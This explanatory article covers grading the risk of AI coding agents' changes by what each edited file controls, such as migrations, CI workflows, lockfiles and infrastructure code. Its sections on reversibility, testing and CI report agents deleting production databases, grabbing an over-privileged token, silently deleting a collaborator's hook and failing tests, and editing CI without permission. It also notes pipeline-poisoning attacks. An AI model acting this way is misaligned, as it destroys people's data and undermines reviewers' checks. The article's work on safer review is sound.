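# Grading the risk of AI code changes by what the changed file controls

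## What does it mean to grade a code change by its consequences?

Software teams grade the risk of a code change to decide how closely to check it. A change is a set of edits to files that someone proposes together. The code-hosting site GitHub calls it a pull request, and Meta, the company behind Facebook, calls it a diff. The grade, such as low, medium or high, determines whether the change needs only automated tests, a colleague's review or a specialist's approval. Grading by consequences means setting the grade mostly by what the edited file controls and what would happen if the edit were wrong, and much less by the length of the edit.

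The idea is older than AI coding tools. Statistical models of software risk go back about 40 years, and models that score individual changes more than 20, according to *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025). Coding agents are new. These AI systems edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction. They produce more changes than people can read closely, so somebody has to choose which ones to read closely.

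### The life of a change

An online shop's customer records include a fax number. (The shop and all its figures are invented.) A manager tells a coding agent to remove fields that nobody uses. The shop's code is in a repository, which stores files and the history of every edit to them. The agent opens a branch, a separate copy to work on, searches the code for the fax field and finds nothing that uses it. It then writes one line that deletes the fax column from the customer database, and records the edit as a commit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a commit as the basic unit of version control and as reversible. Finally, the agent opens a pull request to merge the branch into the main code.

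That one line is a migration, a script that changes a database's schema (the definition of its tables and columns) and sometimes destroys stored data in the process. Two other kinds of file will matter as much. A lockfile lists the exact version of every outside package the software uses. Infrastructure as code is a set of files describing servers, networks and permissions, and a tool creates, changes or deletes those resources to match the files. A consequence class is a group of files in which wrong edits can do similar kinds and amounts of damage.

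The change then goes to continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs its tests on each proposed change. The tests pass, but none of them checks fax numbers, and the test database holds only a dozen made-up customers. A colleague reads the line, agrees that fax is obsolete, and approves. The change merges into the main code ("lands", at Meta) and then deploys, which means it starts to run on the machines customers use. Big companies tend to deploy in steps. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged rollout that includes a canary, a trial on a small part of the system, while engineers watch the logs and are ready to roll back. If something breaks, a team can revert the change by merging an opposite change that restores the files.

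Nothing breaks in the shop for three weeks. Then the accounting department's month-end export fails, because a script in a different repository used the fax column to match wholesale customers to their paper invoices. The team can revert the files and restore the column, but it will be empty, and they can recover the fax numbers only if someone kept a backup.

A risk grade could have determined who had to read the pull request as soon as the agent opened it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a workflow tested at Meta in which software assigns the riskiest 5% of changes an extra reviewer, chosen partly for recent work on the same files. A grade can also be used at the merge to hold a change back for extra checks or approval before it takes effect, which is called gating. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali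 and colleagues, 2024) explains that when Meta gates a change during a sensitive period, the author can wait until the period ends or ask a manager for an exception. At deployment, a high grade could have made the team take precautions. The workflow with the extra reviewer also lets authors clear a warning by adding a plan for safe rollback. For the fax column, a sensible plan would have been to rename it, wait for a full accounting cycle, and only then delete it.

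Low grades are also useful. If a spelling correction on the help page can merge without human review, the reviewer has more time for the migration. Meta already lets some low-risk changes merge this way.

### Likelihood and damage

The agent's line was unlikely to cause harm. Suppose that deleting an apparently unused column goes wrong once in 200 times, and that staff then spend 400 hours rebuilding the lost records. Each such change leads to an average of 2 hours of repair work. Suppose the agent also redesigns the shop's front page, in 300 lines. Redesigns go wrong once in 10 times, but everyone sees the fault within minutes and reverting the change takes an hour of work, so the average is 6 minutes. Although the redesign is 20 times likelier to fail, the migration leads to 20 times as much repair work on average. A reviewer with half an hour should spend it on the one-line migration,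 provided the review has a fair chance of finding the fault. A reviewer who has never heard of the accounting script will probably miss the fault and approve the line, as the colleague did.

Research on change risk has mostly estimated likelihood, the first of these two quantities. Paraspatki and colleagues define risk as the likelihood that a change will introduce a defect after it lands. They use Meta's Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, which is a failure that affects a running service. (Meta's papers call these SEVs or PIs.) Damage is considered only in deciding what counts as an incident. Abreu and colleagues list the loss of a product's core function with no workaround, many critical customer reports of the same fault, and serious problems with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Trivial bugs are excluded, but all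 incidents count equally, whether they lose an afternoon's customer data or a year's.

Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for teams that use agents, bases risk on where a change applies, how easily the team can reverse it and how quickly it reaches users or systems. Editing a README, the text file that introduces a project, has minimal impact, while editing the folder that holds a repository's automation instructions affects the whole pipeline. Microsoft calls such places "small diff, big consequence" areas and rates them high by default, along with the folders for infrastructure and security. Documentation and formatting rate low, dependency updates and safe refactors (rewrites that keep the behaviour the same) rate medium, and deploying to production or touching its secret keys rates critical. These levels are judgements, and the unit offers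 no incident counts to back them. There is some support for the idea that changes outside program logic can also be dangerous. Meta (2025) reports that code changes cause more of its incidents than any other source, but that configuration changes are another large category.

It is possible to put both quantities into one number. *Assay* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence about AI-assisted changes, scores each module of a program as follows:

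risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that depend on it ÷ 10)

The formula uses frequent commits as a sign of instability and the number of dependents as a measure of how much harm a mistake would do. A module with 2 recent commits and 10 dependents scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, while one with 20 commits and no dependents scores 0.5. Because the formula adds the two terms instead of multiplying them as in the shop example, a module that nothing depends on can still look fairly risky.

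The fax column shows a bigger problem. Other code seldom depends on a migration file the way it depends on a shared library, so a new migration with one commit and no dependents would score 0.025, close to the bottom of the scale. Blast radius means how many systems, users or records a faulty change can affect, and counting dependent modules misses the records entirely. This doesn't refute *Assay*, which claims only that its rules are explicit, take little computation and rise with risk, but the usefulness of any formula for damage depends on how well its inputs approximate damage.

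### Where a grade comes from

Teams have four main sources for a grade, and the fax column would fare differently under each:

- A path rule grades a change from the names and locations of the files it touches, so a rule that rates everything in the migrations folder high would stop this one.
- A statistical score estimates risk from records, either those of the file (a file-history score, built on such things as past incidents, size and ownership) or those of the whole change (a change-level score, built on such things as its size and number of files), and a one-line edit to a new file would probably come out low.
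- Effect analysis computes by program what the change would do, and could report that the line will delete 41,000 stored fax numbers.
- A language model can read the edit along with its description and the surrounding code, and might warn that software outside the repository could still use the column.

Effect analysis and the language model's reading both produce semantic scores, meaning scores based on what the edit does. The path rule's score doesn't depend on what the edit does. It is right in this case, but it would be the same for a migration that had no significant effect.

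### Gating rate and capture rate

To compare such scores, a team needs to measure two rates. The gating rate is the share of all changes that the team holds back. The capture rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful changes that the team holds back. Suppose the shop has grown, and its agents and programmers now propose 1,000 changes a week, of which 20 are harmful. If the team holds back 100 changes at random, the gating rate is 10%. On average, those 100 will include 2 of the 20 harmful changes, so the average capture rate is also 10%. Abreu and colleagues use random gating as their baseline, which catches X% of incidents on average when X% of changes are gated, assuming that only changes cause incidents. A useful score catches far more than X% of incidents while gating the same share of changes.

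Adams and colleagues give an example of what Meta wants from its score: flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In the shop, that would stop 12 of the 20 harmful changes. It would also hold up 88 harmless ones and let the other 8 harmful ones through, so even a very good score leaves a lot of wasted checking and some damage.

The two rates have to be considered together, since holding back every change gives a perfect capture rate. Companies do this in a code freeze, a ban on changes during a busy period such as a holiday sale. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, reports that freezes there block all changes although only about 5% of commits have historically caused incidents. At that rate, a freeze holds up about 19 harmless commits for each harmful one. *A Preliminary Study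 on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, a small fraction of which can cause severe incidents.

The capture rate can also overstate how much harm a model would prevent. When Mockus and colleagues write that a model "would capture" an incident, they mean that it would have predicted the change as risky, not that a second reviewer would then have found the fault. The capture rate also ignores the size of the harm. Suppose 8 of the shop's 20 harmful changes cause a loss of 400 hours each and the other 12 a loss of one hour each. A score that flags only the 12 smaller ones has a capture rate of 60%, but those changes account for less than half a percent of the hours lost. A score that flags the 8 larger ones and 4 of the smaller ones also has a capture rate of 60%, and those changes account for nearly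 all the hours lost.

### More code than reviewers

A team that can read every change carefully has little need to grade changes by their consequences. Meta was closer to being able to do that before agents. Adams and colleagues report that over a year the lines of code in each change landed by a human rose by 105.9%, while the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of that growth to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues don't quantify the fall and withhold exact dates, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the size of the backlog.

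At the same growth rates, the shop's reviewers could closely read a much smaller share of changes. Suppose they had time to read 100 of the original 1,000 closely. With 51% more changes, each about twice as long, the same hours would cover about 49 out of 1,510, or roughly 3%. The number of harmful changes may well grow at the same time. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, a software vendor's account of its own engineering team, reports that merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most new code, and that incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes. This is one company's experience, but it is what one would expect if the average change stayed about as dangerous as before.

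Reviewers outside Meta are under pressure too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that with AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimate that adopting the full range of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, multiplies lines of code by about 17 but software releases by only 1.3. They attribute the gap to the stages that still depend on people, including review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announces an Anthropic product, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. It reports that Anthropic's code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told Anthropic that they had the same problem and that many changes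 were only being skimmed.

Using AI reviewers may not be enough to keep up with the volume of code changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, which found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. However, the most overloaded teams may have adopted AI review soonest, which would hide a benefit in a survey like this. The strategies developers rated most useful included giving review more resources, moving some of the burden back to code authors, and directing reviewers' attention to the most important concerns.

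## What does each kind of file control, and how much damage can a wrong edit do?

To point reviewers at the most important changes, a team first has to know what its files control. It can sort the files into consequence classes by working out what would happen if an edit to each kind of file were wrong.

### Six tests

Six questions do most of the sorting:

- What does the file act on? The text of a help page affects what visitors read, while a migration affects stored records.
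- With whose permissions does it act? Code on the shop's front page runs in a visitor's browser, while a deployment script may run under an account that can delete servers.
- When does the edit take effect? It may be at the next deployment, within seconds, or even before anyone merges it.
- How far does the effect spread? The blast radius may be one page, one service or every later change to the repository.
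- Does reverting the edit undo the damage?
- Would an existing check notice the fault before it does harm?

Whether a change can be reverted probably deserves the most weight, because version control restores only files. It can't undo the leak of a customer list or recall a wrong invoice that has already been sent. Microsoft recommends full automation only where failures are reversible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts three incidents in which a coding agent deleted a production database, the live one that customers depend on. In each case, the data survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach. At SaaStr in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the database during a code freeze, and the platform's rollback restored the data. At DataTalks.Club in February 2026, an agent ran a command that destroyed the database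 and its automatic snapshots, and the data was restored a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. At PocketOS in April 2026, an agent deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups, but the hosting provider had its own backups.

The PocketOS incident also shows why permissions need a separate question. The agent was working on a staging system, a test copy of the real one, when its credentials failed. It found a token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file, and that token allowed far more than the task required. The possible damage depended on which credentials the agent could reach, however small its task was.

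A passing test suite can be weak evidence that an edit is safe. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark in which a project changes while the agent is working on it, includes a case where the agent had to make the web framework Django cancel out matching instructions to add and remove a database index. Partway through, a collaborator added a shared policy hook, a piece of code that every such cancellation had to call. The agent called the hook at first, then deleted it and wrote its own comparison. All 39 of the task's original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work caught the deletion.

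### How safety engineers class software

Safety engineers have similar schemes for software in weapons and medical devices. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over hardware, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from historical data.

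At the top of the scale, autonomous software can cause an accident before anyone or anything can step in. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or an operator to act. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something else has to complete, with independent protection against each known hazard. Influential software only informs an operator's decisions. Severity runs from catastrophic (a death, or a loss of at least $10 million) to negligible (no lost work day, and a loss under $100,000). The 2012 text combines the two scales into an index from 1 to 5:

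| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much checking the software needs. At 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At 2 they can skip the code analysis, at 3 the design analysis as well, and at 4 only safety-specific testing remains. The standard states outright that this matrix is not an assessment of risk. (The edition now in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), known as Change 1.)

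A migration that runs on the live database as soon as it merges is a lot like autonomous software. If an administrator has to start it by hand, with a tested backup ready, it's closer to the redundant category, and the index for a catastrophic failure improves from 1 to 2. The objection to historical data is weaker here than for a weapons programme with one-off software, because a company that lands tens of thousands of changes a day in the same codebase can count which ones failed.

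Medical device makers use a simpler scheme from the international standard IEC 62304. The Johner Institute, which trains and advises these manufacturers, summarises the standard's classes by the worst possible result: no injury in class A, no serious injury in class B, and death or serious injury in class C. A 2015 amendment, the IEC's *Medical device software*, made the classification risk-based, so safeguards outside the software now count. Manufacturers assume that the software will fail when choosing a class, but the Johner Institute points out that they tend to overlook that the assumption serves only this purpose. Grading by consequences likewise means assuming that an edit is wrong and leaving the chance of a wrong edit to other methods.

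Several of the standard's rules suit code changes. A system takes the highest class of any of its components, and a pull request that edits forty help pages and one migration should likewise get the migration's grade. Software that nobody has classified falls into class C, though in a repository with many unusual file types that rule might hold back more changes than people could review. Only safeguards outside the software can lower its class. A component that monitors another component of the same system can reduce the risk but not the class. This matters when a change edits its own tests.

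The Johner Institute warns that arguing about a class sometimes takes more time than the lower class would save, and recommends meeting the class C requirements throughout. A team with 1,000 changes a week can't do that, but it can keep the number of classes small. The number of classes in the standard isn't settled either. An early draft of the second edition cut it from three to two, but according to the Johner Institute, as of July 2026 the drafters still had to publish another committee draft, and the final text might not appear until 2029.

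### Schemas and migrations

Suppose the shop's agent adds an optional column for a delivery note. Existing rows leave it blank, and existing code ignores it. If the team later decides against the column, it can drop it and lose only the notes that customers have written since. Dropping the fax column was also a one-line change in the same folder, but it destroyed records and broke a script in another repository. The risk of adding a required column is between these two. It destroys nothing, but any older program that still adds customers without filling it in will start to fail.

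How much lost data the team can recover depends on the database and on what someone set up beforehand. Kaya and colleagues used a script to apply 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, to four relational databases. The minimum backup that each vendor documents was enough to undo every loss of protected rows. In a second experiment, small AI models worked as agents on nine kinds of database with default settings and no backup. Permanent losses ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with a loss, however, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. The rate of permanent loss also ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% between models, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database.

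These agents ran commands directly rather than proposing migrations, but a migration sends the same kinds of command to the same databases. The bigger difference is timing. The researchers attempted recovery within minutes of each mistake, while the shop's team found out about the fax numbers after three weeks. By then, restoring a whole backup from before the migration would have wiped out three weeks of orders, so someone would have had to extract the one column from the old copy and match it to the current customers.

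Restricting an agent's database permissions does not reliably prevent data loss. Kaya and colleagues also gave the agents accounts that followed each vendor's advice on minimal privileges, and most of these accounts couldn't drop or truncate tables. On four of the databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss of original rows barely changed, largely because the accounts could still delete rows one by one or in bulk. A migration tool usually can't work with such an account anyway, because its job is to change the schema.

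### CI configuration

A CI workflow file lists the steps that the build service runs on each change. It determines which tests run and often how the software is deployed, which requires giving the service secrets such as passwords and signing keys. Suppose a payment test keeps failing, and the shop's agent edits the workflow to run only the quick tests, which don't include it. The agent's change then passes, and so will every later change that breaks payments, whoever proposes it.

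A workflow edit can also take effect before anyone has reviewed it, because on GitHub a pull request from a branch of the same repository normally triggers the branch's own version of the workflow. If the agent adds a step that sends debugging output to an outside service, and the output includes the deployment key, the key leaves the company while the pull request is still open. Reverting the file doesn't undo the leak, so the team has to replace the key and find out whether anyone used it.

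Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call the first problem circular verification. When a change alters the workflow meant to validate it, a passing result provides no independent assurance. Security specialists call the malicious version poisoned pipeline execution, in which an outsider's contribution rewrites the workflow to run the outsider's commands on the build machine. As with the medical rule about outside safeguards, somebody or something that the change can't edit has to check it.

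### Manifests and lockfiles

A manifest lists the outside packages that a program depends on directly, often with a range of acceptable versions, while the lockfile also covers the packages that those packages need. Suppose an agent changes one line of the shop's manifest to move an image-resizing library from version 2.4 to 2.5. This one-digit edit brings in every change between the two versions, perhaps thousands of lines of code that the reviewer almost certainly won't read. That code runs with the shop's own permissions, and with some package managers it can also run commands on the build machine during installation.

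Tests will often catch a new dependency version that doesn't work, but they aren't designed to catch one that works and is unsafe. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for humans. A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Getting the patch required a major upgrade, the kind that may break existing code, for 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 12.9% of the humans'. These results are good evidence that changing a dependency line can affect security even when tests pass. They are weak evidence that agents choose worse than humans, because the two groups may have worked on different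 tasks.

Blocking such changes too eagerly may leave known vulnerabilities open while the fixes wait for review. In the same data, agents' dependency changes removed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while humans' removed 1,975 and introduced 659.

### Login and permission code

The shop lets customers open only their own orders. Support staff complain that they can't open orders, and an agent fixes this by changing the condition from "owns this order" to "is logged in". Staff can now open every order, but so can any customer who logs in and changes the order number in the web address. Each order includes a name, a home address and a list of purchases.

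If a wrong edit lets customers open each other's orders, nothing crashes, and pages load as fast as before. A test that a customer can open their own order still passes. The suite would catch the fault only if someone had written a test that a customer can't open another customer's order, and programmers find it easier to think of what a feature should do than of everything it shouldn't. Reverting the line fixes the fault but doesn't retrieve any addresses that people have already copied, and the shop may have to notify its customers. The fault exposes every account, even though the edited line may be in an ordinary file about orders rather than in a folder with "login" or "security" in its name.

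### Infrastructure as code

A cloud tool such as Terraform decides what to change by comparing the infrastructure files with the state, its record of what exists. In the shop's file for the customer database, an agent could make either of two one-word edits, perhaps three lines apart. Changing a label from "web team" to "shop team" affects only a monthly cost report. But if the agent changes a setting that the cloud provider fixes when it creates a database, the tool can apply the edit only by deleting the database and creating a new, empty one.

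Terraform's state file is a separate source of risk. In the DataTalks.Club incident, as Kaya and colleagues describe it, the agent ran Terraform's destroy command with an outdated state file. The result would have been the same even if the files under review had been flawless. Terraform also acts with the permissions of a cloud account, which can usually delete the company's servers because it needs enough access to create them.

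A grade for this class therefore needs more than the kind of file. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) classifies each infrastructure change by its action and by the type of resource it affects, based on the edit itself rather than the pull request's title. Two researchers independently classified 80 pull requests and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 for actions and 0.90 for resource types (1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). So people can make these distinctions consistently, and programs that preview the effects of such an edit often can too.

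### Runtime configuration and feature flags

Runtime configuration means values a program reads while it's running, such as a time limit or the address of a payment service. A feature flag is a setting that turns a feature on or off, sometimes for only a share of users. Suppose the shop wants to try a new discount calculation on 1% of customers, and an agent enters 100 instead of 1. The new value reaches every customer within a minute, without the staged rollout a code change would have gone through. The calculation has a bug, which staff notice after 20 minutes. They set the flag to zero, which stops the fault at once, but the shop has already accepted 600 orders at the wrong price.

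Flag edits take effect quickly, so they can cause a fault quickly, but they are also often the fastest way to stop one. A careful team puts new code behind a flag that starts off, so that deploying the code does nothing. This makes the code change safer but moves the danger to the later edit that turns the flag on. A team that grades code changes strictly but lets flag edits through unread is probably putting its effort in the wrong place, since configuration changes are a large category among Meta's incidents.

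### Tests and monitoring settings

Deleting a test raises the chance that a later fault gets through, though the deletion itself doesn't harm any customer. No one can tell in advance which fault it will be or when it will happen. Monitoring settings work the same way. Suppose the shop's system alerts an engineer when more than 2% of payments fail, and an agent told to reduce noisy alerts raises the limit to 50%. The next month, the payment provider starts rejecting one type of card, 8% of payments fail, and the shop learns of it from angry customers.

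Reverting an edit that removed a check doesn't catch what got through while the check was missing, so a team that restores a deleted test should also run it against everything merged since the deletion. Running the test suite won't reveal the deletion, because the suite can't fail on a test it no longer contains. Adding a test is nearly always harmless, so this class includes edits at both ends of the risk scale. Whether an edit adds or removes checking is a better guide to its risk than the folder the file is in.

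### Files that coding agents read

Many repositories now contain instruction files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which record how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI load these files at the start of every session and pass them to the model as instructions, though they look like documentation to a person. The model receives the project's code only as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take over an agent.

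In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the code followed one convention and the instruction file prescribed another, then had Claude Code and Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly did what the file prescribed. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file giving existing code priority, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and stopped rewriting it.

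So a single sentence in a text file reversed most of what two agents did across 40 projects. The projects were small and artificial, with deliberate contradictions, and the agents didn't always follow the file. Claude Code followed it in fewer than half of its choices about how to represent money. Still, if someone writes "amounts are in euros" in the shop's instruction file, and the shop's code counts in cents, the error may appear in any feature that an agent builds from then on. Features already built with the error will still need fixing after the sentence is corrected.

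Permission files are more obviously dangerous than instruction files. They list the commands an agent may run without asking and the outside tools it can start. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) searched 2,660 public agent setups and found that 409 (15.4%) either approved a broad range of commands in advance or loaded a tool package without fixing its version. One such approval lets an agent run any Python program. The study did not measure whether these settings led to harm.

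Kapner and colleagues first counted blanket approval of the file-search command "find" as dangerous, because "find" can start other programs. But Claude Code excluded those uses from the approval, and correcting this mistake removed 62 findings. The effect of a line in a permission file depends on the program that reads it, and may change with that program's next version.

### Documentation and content

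Most edits to documentation and page content do little harm. If an agent misspells a word in the shop's help pages, a few readers notice and somebody fixes it. No program acts on the text, and reverting the edit undoes all the damage.

The exceptions are texts that people act on. If the returns page gives customers 140 days where the shop meant 14, the shop may have to honour the longer period for everyone who bought something before the error was fixed. A wrong command in the guide to restoring backups can go unnoticed for a year, until an engineer needs it in an emergency. Tests seldom catch either kind of mistake. A team could keep a short list of such pages (prices, legal terms, emergency procedures) and give everything else in the class the lowest grade.

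### The classes compared

The table applies the six tests to each class of file, with ordinary application code for comparison. The entries describe the more damaging kind of wrong edit and are based on how each mechanism works, not on incident counts.

| Class | Acts on | With whose permissions | Takes effect | Spreads to | Does reverting undo it? | Would a check notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
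| Schemas and migrations | Stored records | The database administrator's | When the migration runs | All software that uses the data | Not if it deleted data | Seldom, if the user is in another repository |
| CI configuration | Tests, builds, deployments | The pipeline's, often with secrets | Often before the merge | Every later change | Not for leaked secrets | Poorly, since the change edits the check |
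| Manifests and lockfiles | Outside code | The application's and the build machine's | At the next installation | Everything that uses the package | Usually, unless the new code stole or damaged data | Breakage often, unsafe versions only with a scanner |
| Login and permission code | Who can see and do what | The application's | At deployment | Up to every account | Closes the hole, recalls nothing | Only if tests attempt forbidden access |
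| Infrastructure as code | Servers, networks, databases | A powerful cloud account's | When the tool applies the files | Up to the whole service | Rebuilds resources without their data | Yes, if someone reads the preview |
| Runtime configuration and flags | Running programs | The running program's | Within seconds or minutes | Everyone the setting covers | Stops the fault, keeps its results | Mostly afterwards, through monitoring |
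| Tests and monitoring settings | The checks themselves | Few that matter | At the next run | Later faults | Restores the check, not what got past it | Hardly ever |
| Agent instruction and permission files | What agents write and run | The agent's | At the next session | Every later agent change | Not for code already written | Sometimes, through tests of the later code |
| Documentation and content | Readers | None | On publication | Readers | Nearly always | Seldom |
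| Ordinary application code | Features | The application's | At deployment | Usually one feature | Usually, unless it saved bad data | Often |

Soualhi and Suleiman classify files differently. They sorted the files of 26,999 pull requests from mid-2025 with a program that tries four tiers in order and stops at the first match. Tier 1 covers files that are clearly infrastructure wherever they are in the repository: CI pipelines, definitions of containers (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run) and cloud definitions. Tier 2 covers tests, identified by folder and file name. Tier 3 covers files that only their location identifies as infrastructure, such as a shell script in a tools folder. Tier 4 separates the application's source code and configuration from the rest, which is labeled "auxiliary maintenance". The study counts a pull request that touches only tests, documentation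 or lockfiles as a maintenance chore and describes such work as low-risk.

Putting lockfiles in the same class as documentation made sense for studying how long pull requests wait when they combine features with infrastructure. It would be a mistake when grading risk, because a new version of a payment library would get the same grade as a corrected README. Microsoft puts dependency updates a level above documentation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a safety prompt that lists removing or downgrading a package as hard to reverse and requires the user's confirmation, but the list doesn't include adding one. The vulnerable versions that Singla and colleagues counted support grading dependency changes at Microsoft's middle level or higher, including additions, which bring in unread code just as updates do.

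Sources also disagree about whether a CI edit is reversible. The same safety prompt lists changes to CI pipelines as hard to reverse. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which rates how far agents exceed their instructions, gives an example in which an agent fixes the time zone in a CI file without permission. The audit treats the pipeline as the highest-consequence system involved, because teammates share it, but counts the edit as recoverable. Both views can be right, because restoring a time zone takes a minute, but replacing a key leaked through a CI edit takes longer and may come too late to prevent misuse.

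In the same example, the agent also deletes failing tests, which the audit rates as the most consequential of its silent actions, although the tests remain in the version history. Soualhi and Suleiman would count a pull request that only edited tests as maintenance. Their main groups also exclude the 2.7% to 2.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed only specialised schemas, such as Protocol Buffers and GraphQL files, which define the format of data that programs exchange. Database migrations have no tier of their own, so one written in Python would presumably count as application code, the same tier as the shop's front page.

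## How do path rules grade a change, and where do they go wrong?

Path rules are the simplest way to turn consequence classes into grades because they need only each file's path, such as `docs/returns.md`, which gives the file's name and the folders that contain it.

### From file names to a grade

A program that applies path rules works in four steps:

1. List every file that the change adds, edits, deletes or renames. A renamed file counts under both its old and its new path.
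2. Compare each path with an ordered list of patterns.
3. Give the file the class and level of the pattern that applies.
4. Combine the levels of all the files into one grade for the change.

Most tools write the patterns as globs, in which `*` stands for any characters within one file or folder name and `**` for any number of nested folders. In the usual notation, `docs/*` matches `docs/returns.md` but misses `docs/help/returns.md`, while `docs/**` matches both. The shop's list might look like this:

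| Pattern | Class | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| `**` | Ordinary code | Medium | 2 |
| `docs/**` | Documentation | Low | 1 |
| `**/package-lock.json` | Lockfile | Medium | 3 |
| `.github/workflows/**` | CI configuration | High | 5 |
| `db/migrations/**` | Migration | High | 6 |

Many files match more than one pattern. The returns page matches both `**` and `docs/**`, so the shop needs a rule for choosing between them. If the last match wins, the general patterns go at the top and the exceptions below them. This order is easy to get wrong. For example, someone might add `**/*.yml` at the bottom with a low level because the shop keeps its translated page texts in `.yml` files. The test workflow, `.github/workflows/test.yml`, then matches the new line too, and its level drops from high to low although nobody edited the line about workflows.

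Letting the strictest match win avoids this mistake. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes this approach for terminal commands in the code editor VS Code, where a command that matches any pattern requiring approval needs approval, even if another pattern allows it. The order of the lines no longer matters, but nobody can write an exception to a stricter rule. A README inside the migrations folder would still be graded high. The shop would also have to apply its catch-all line only to files that match nothing else, or that line would raise every documentation page to medium.

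### Highest class or added points

Suppose a manager asks the agent to remove everything to do with faxes. The agent's pull request changes four files: a documentation page that lists the customer fields (low risk); the lockfile, which loses a fax-sending library (medium); the test workflow, which loses the step that tests faxing (high); and the migration that drops the column (high).

Under a highest-class rule like the one for medical software, the change is high because two of its files are. Under an added-points rule, the program sums the points, 1 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 15, and compares the total with fixed limits. If the shop counts up to 3 points as low, 4 to 9 as medium and 10 or more as high, the change is again high. The two rules give different results when the agent proposes the same files separately, or many harmless files together:

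| Change | Highest class | Added points |
|---|---|---|
| All four files | High | 15, high |
| Migration alone | High | 6, medium |
| Workflow alone | High | 5, medium |
| Lockfile alone | Medium | 3, low |
| Documentation page alone | Low | 1, low |
| Twelve documentation pages | Low | 12, high |

If an agent opened one pull request per file, the high grade would become two mediums and two lows, but the database would still lose the column. This can happen without any intent to lower the grade, since many teams ask agents for small pull requests. Splitting can't lower the highest grade under a highest-class rule, because one of the parts always contains the file with the highest level. It helps a little under that rule, because the documentation page can merge without waiting for the people who check migrations.

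The shop could give migrations and workflows 10 points each, which would make either one high by itself, but twelve spelling corrections would still come out high. Adding points is useful when a change includes both a migration and a workflow edit. The workflow edit can remove the test that would have caught a fault in the migration, so the combination is probably more dangerous than either alone, yet a highest-class rule grades all three the same. A sensible compromise is to let the highest class set the grade and use points only to decide which high changes reviewers look at first.

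### Code owners

Many teams already use path rules without calling them risk grades. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a CODEOWNERS file, in which each line lists a pattern followed by the people or teams responsible for the matching files. If several patterns match a file, the last one determines its owners. When someone opens a pull request, GitHub requests a review from the owners of the changed files. An administrator can also block the merge until an owner approves.

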